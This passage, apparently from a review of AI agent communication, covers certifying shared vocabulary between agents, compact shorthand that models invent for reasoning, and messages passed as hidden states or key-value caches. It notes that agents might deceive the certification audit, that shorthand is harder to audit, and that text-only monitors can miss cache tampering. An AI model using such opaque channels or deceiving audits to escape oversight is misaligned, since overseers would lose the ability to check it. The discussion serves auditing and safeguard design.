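1. Show both agents the same events and ask whether the term applies. Each answers yes, no or undecided, and a public record stores the answers.
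2. Count the events where both gave a definite answer, and how often those answers conflict.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the true rate of conflict, with 95 per cent confidence. Keep the term if this limit is below a threshold, such as 5 per cent, and both agents give definite answers often enough.
4. Let the agents use only the terms that pass when a decision depends on agreement, and repeat the test from time to time.

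The third step sets a high bar for small samples. If the agents never conflict in *k* comparisons, the upper limit is

*z*² ÷ (*k* + *z*²)

where *z* is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. Fifty comparisons without a single conflict give a limit of 5.1 per cent, so the term fails. It would pass with 52.

In simulations with six colour terms, the researchers varied how differently two agents used the words. The table shows how often the agents contradicted each other.

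| How the agents differ | All terms | Certified terms only | Average number of terms certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Different meanings for some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Unrelated meanings | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

These are reductions of 72 per cent in the second row and 96 per cent in the third. The larger reduction is less useful than it sounds, because in 95 of 100 runs no term passed and the agents were left without a certified vocabulary.

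The researchers also trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B on different examples of content moderation. The terms "benign" and "sensitive" passed certification, while "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed. Restricting the agents to the two certified terms cut disagreement by 51 per cent, from 5.3 to 2.6 per cent. With 50 test events and two terms, 2.6 per cent represents only one or two conflicts.

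Meanings can also change after the test. In a simulation, changing how one agent used a term raised disagreement on certified terms from 2.2 to 4.6 per cent. Retesting removed the term and brought the rate back to about 2 per cent. The agents could restore the term if one adopted the other's usage and they passed the test again.

Certification only makes it more likely that agents mean the same thing by a word, and it covers only single words, so agents that agree on "high" and on "risk" may still differ on "high-risk". It also assumes that agents answer the test honestly. Schoenegger and colleagues thought it unlikely that models could keep up a deception throughout the audit, but this becomes less safe to assume as models improve. Certification also would not have saved the agreements in the negotiation game, because both agents already knew what "wood" meant.

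### Shorthand that models invent

Certified terms are ordinary words, so people can read them. Some researchers give up part of that readability for speed. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) asked models to design compact notations for reasoning. A written card lists each notation's symbols, grammar and rules. They tried the notations on practice questions, kept those that led to correct answers in few *tokens* (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and asked the models to improve them over several generations.

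Correct answers tie this shorthand to the task, much as the shared reward does in Lewis's game, but the models start with mathematical symbols and abbreviations they already know. On competition mathematics (MATH-500), Qwen3-8B answered 86.8 per cent of questions correctly when it reasoned in shorthand, using 257 tokens on average, compared with 87.2 per cent and 878 tokens in ordinary prose. On the harder AIME questions, the shorthand saved less than half of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 46.1 to 43.7 per cent. These counts exclude the cards the model has to read, which are 500 to 2,000 tokens long.

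Another model can use the shorthand by reading the card, but may not use it as well. Qwen3-8B scored 81.8 per cent on MATH-500 with notations from the smaller Qwen3-4B, five points lower than with its own. But Qwen3-32B did well with notations from Qwen3-8B, so the loss is not inevitable. People can read the card too, but Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the compressed reasoning is harder to audit. They suggest that the system end with a readable explanation. Because that explanation would be new text, an auditor would still need to check that it matches the shorthand.

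### Messages made of internal states

Agents can also communicate without words by passing each other the numbers inside their networks. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, reviews eighteen works on such agents. They may send *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network, or *hidden states*, the lists that a later layer produces. Many send the *key-value cache*, which stores what the network has computed about every token so far, so the receiver can continue as if it had read the same text.

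Passing hidden states instead of text saves the sender from writing a message and the receiver from processing it. It may also preserve more information. Choosing one token conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state typically has thousands of numbers and can represent the alternatives the model considered and how uncertain it was. But more data does not always make a message more useful. When Zhang and Emu tested such channels, messages about the wrong problem produced much of the apparent gain.

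An internal state is a list of numbers, and its relation to the task depends on the network that produced it. Two copies of one model interpret the numbers the same way, so they can communicate without first learning a shared language. Different models interpret them differently, even if their lists have the same length, so the designer has to train a translator between them. The channel is therefore grounded for a copy of the sender and close to ungrounded for any other model.

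People cannot read these messages without special tools. Liu reports evidence that a monitor checking only the agents' text can miss tampering with the cache, and recommends a hybrid when agents have to be audited or belong to different organizations. The sender would write a short readable statement, attach the internal state, and bind the two with a cryptographic seal. The seal would show that nobody had altered the attachment on the way, but the attachment could still convey something different from the statement.
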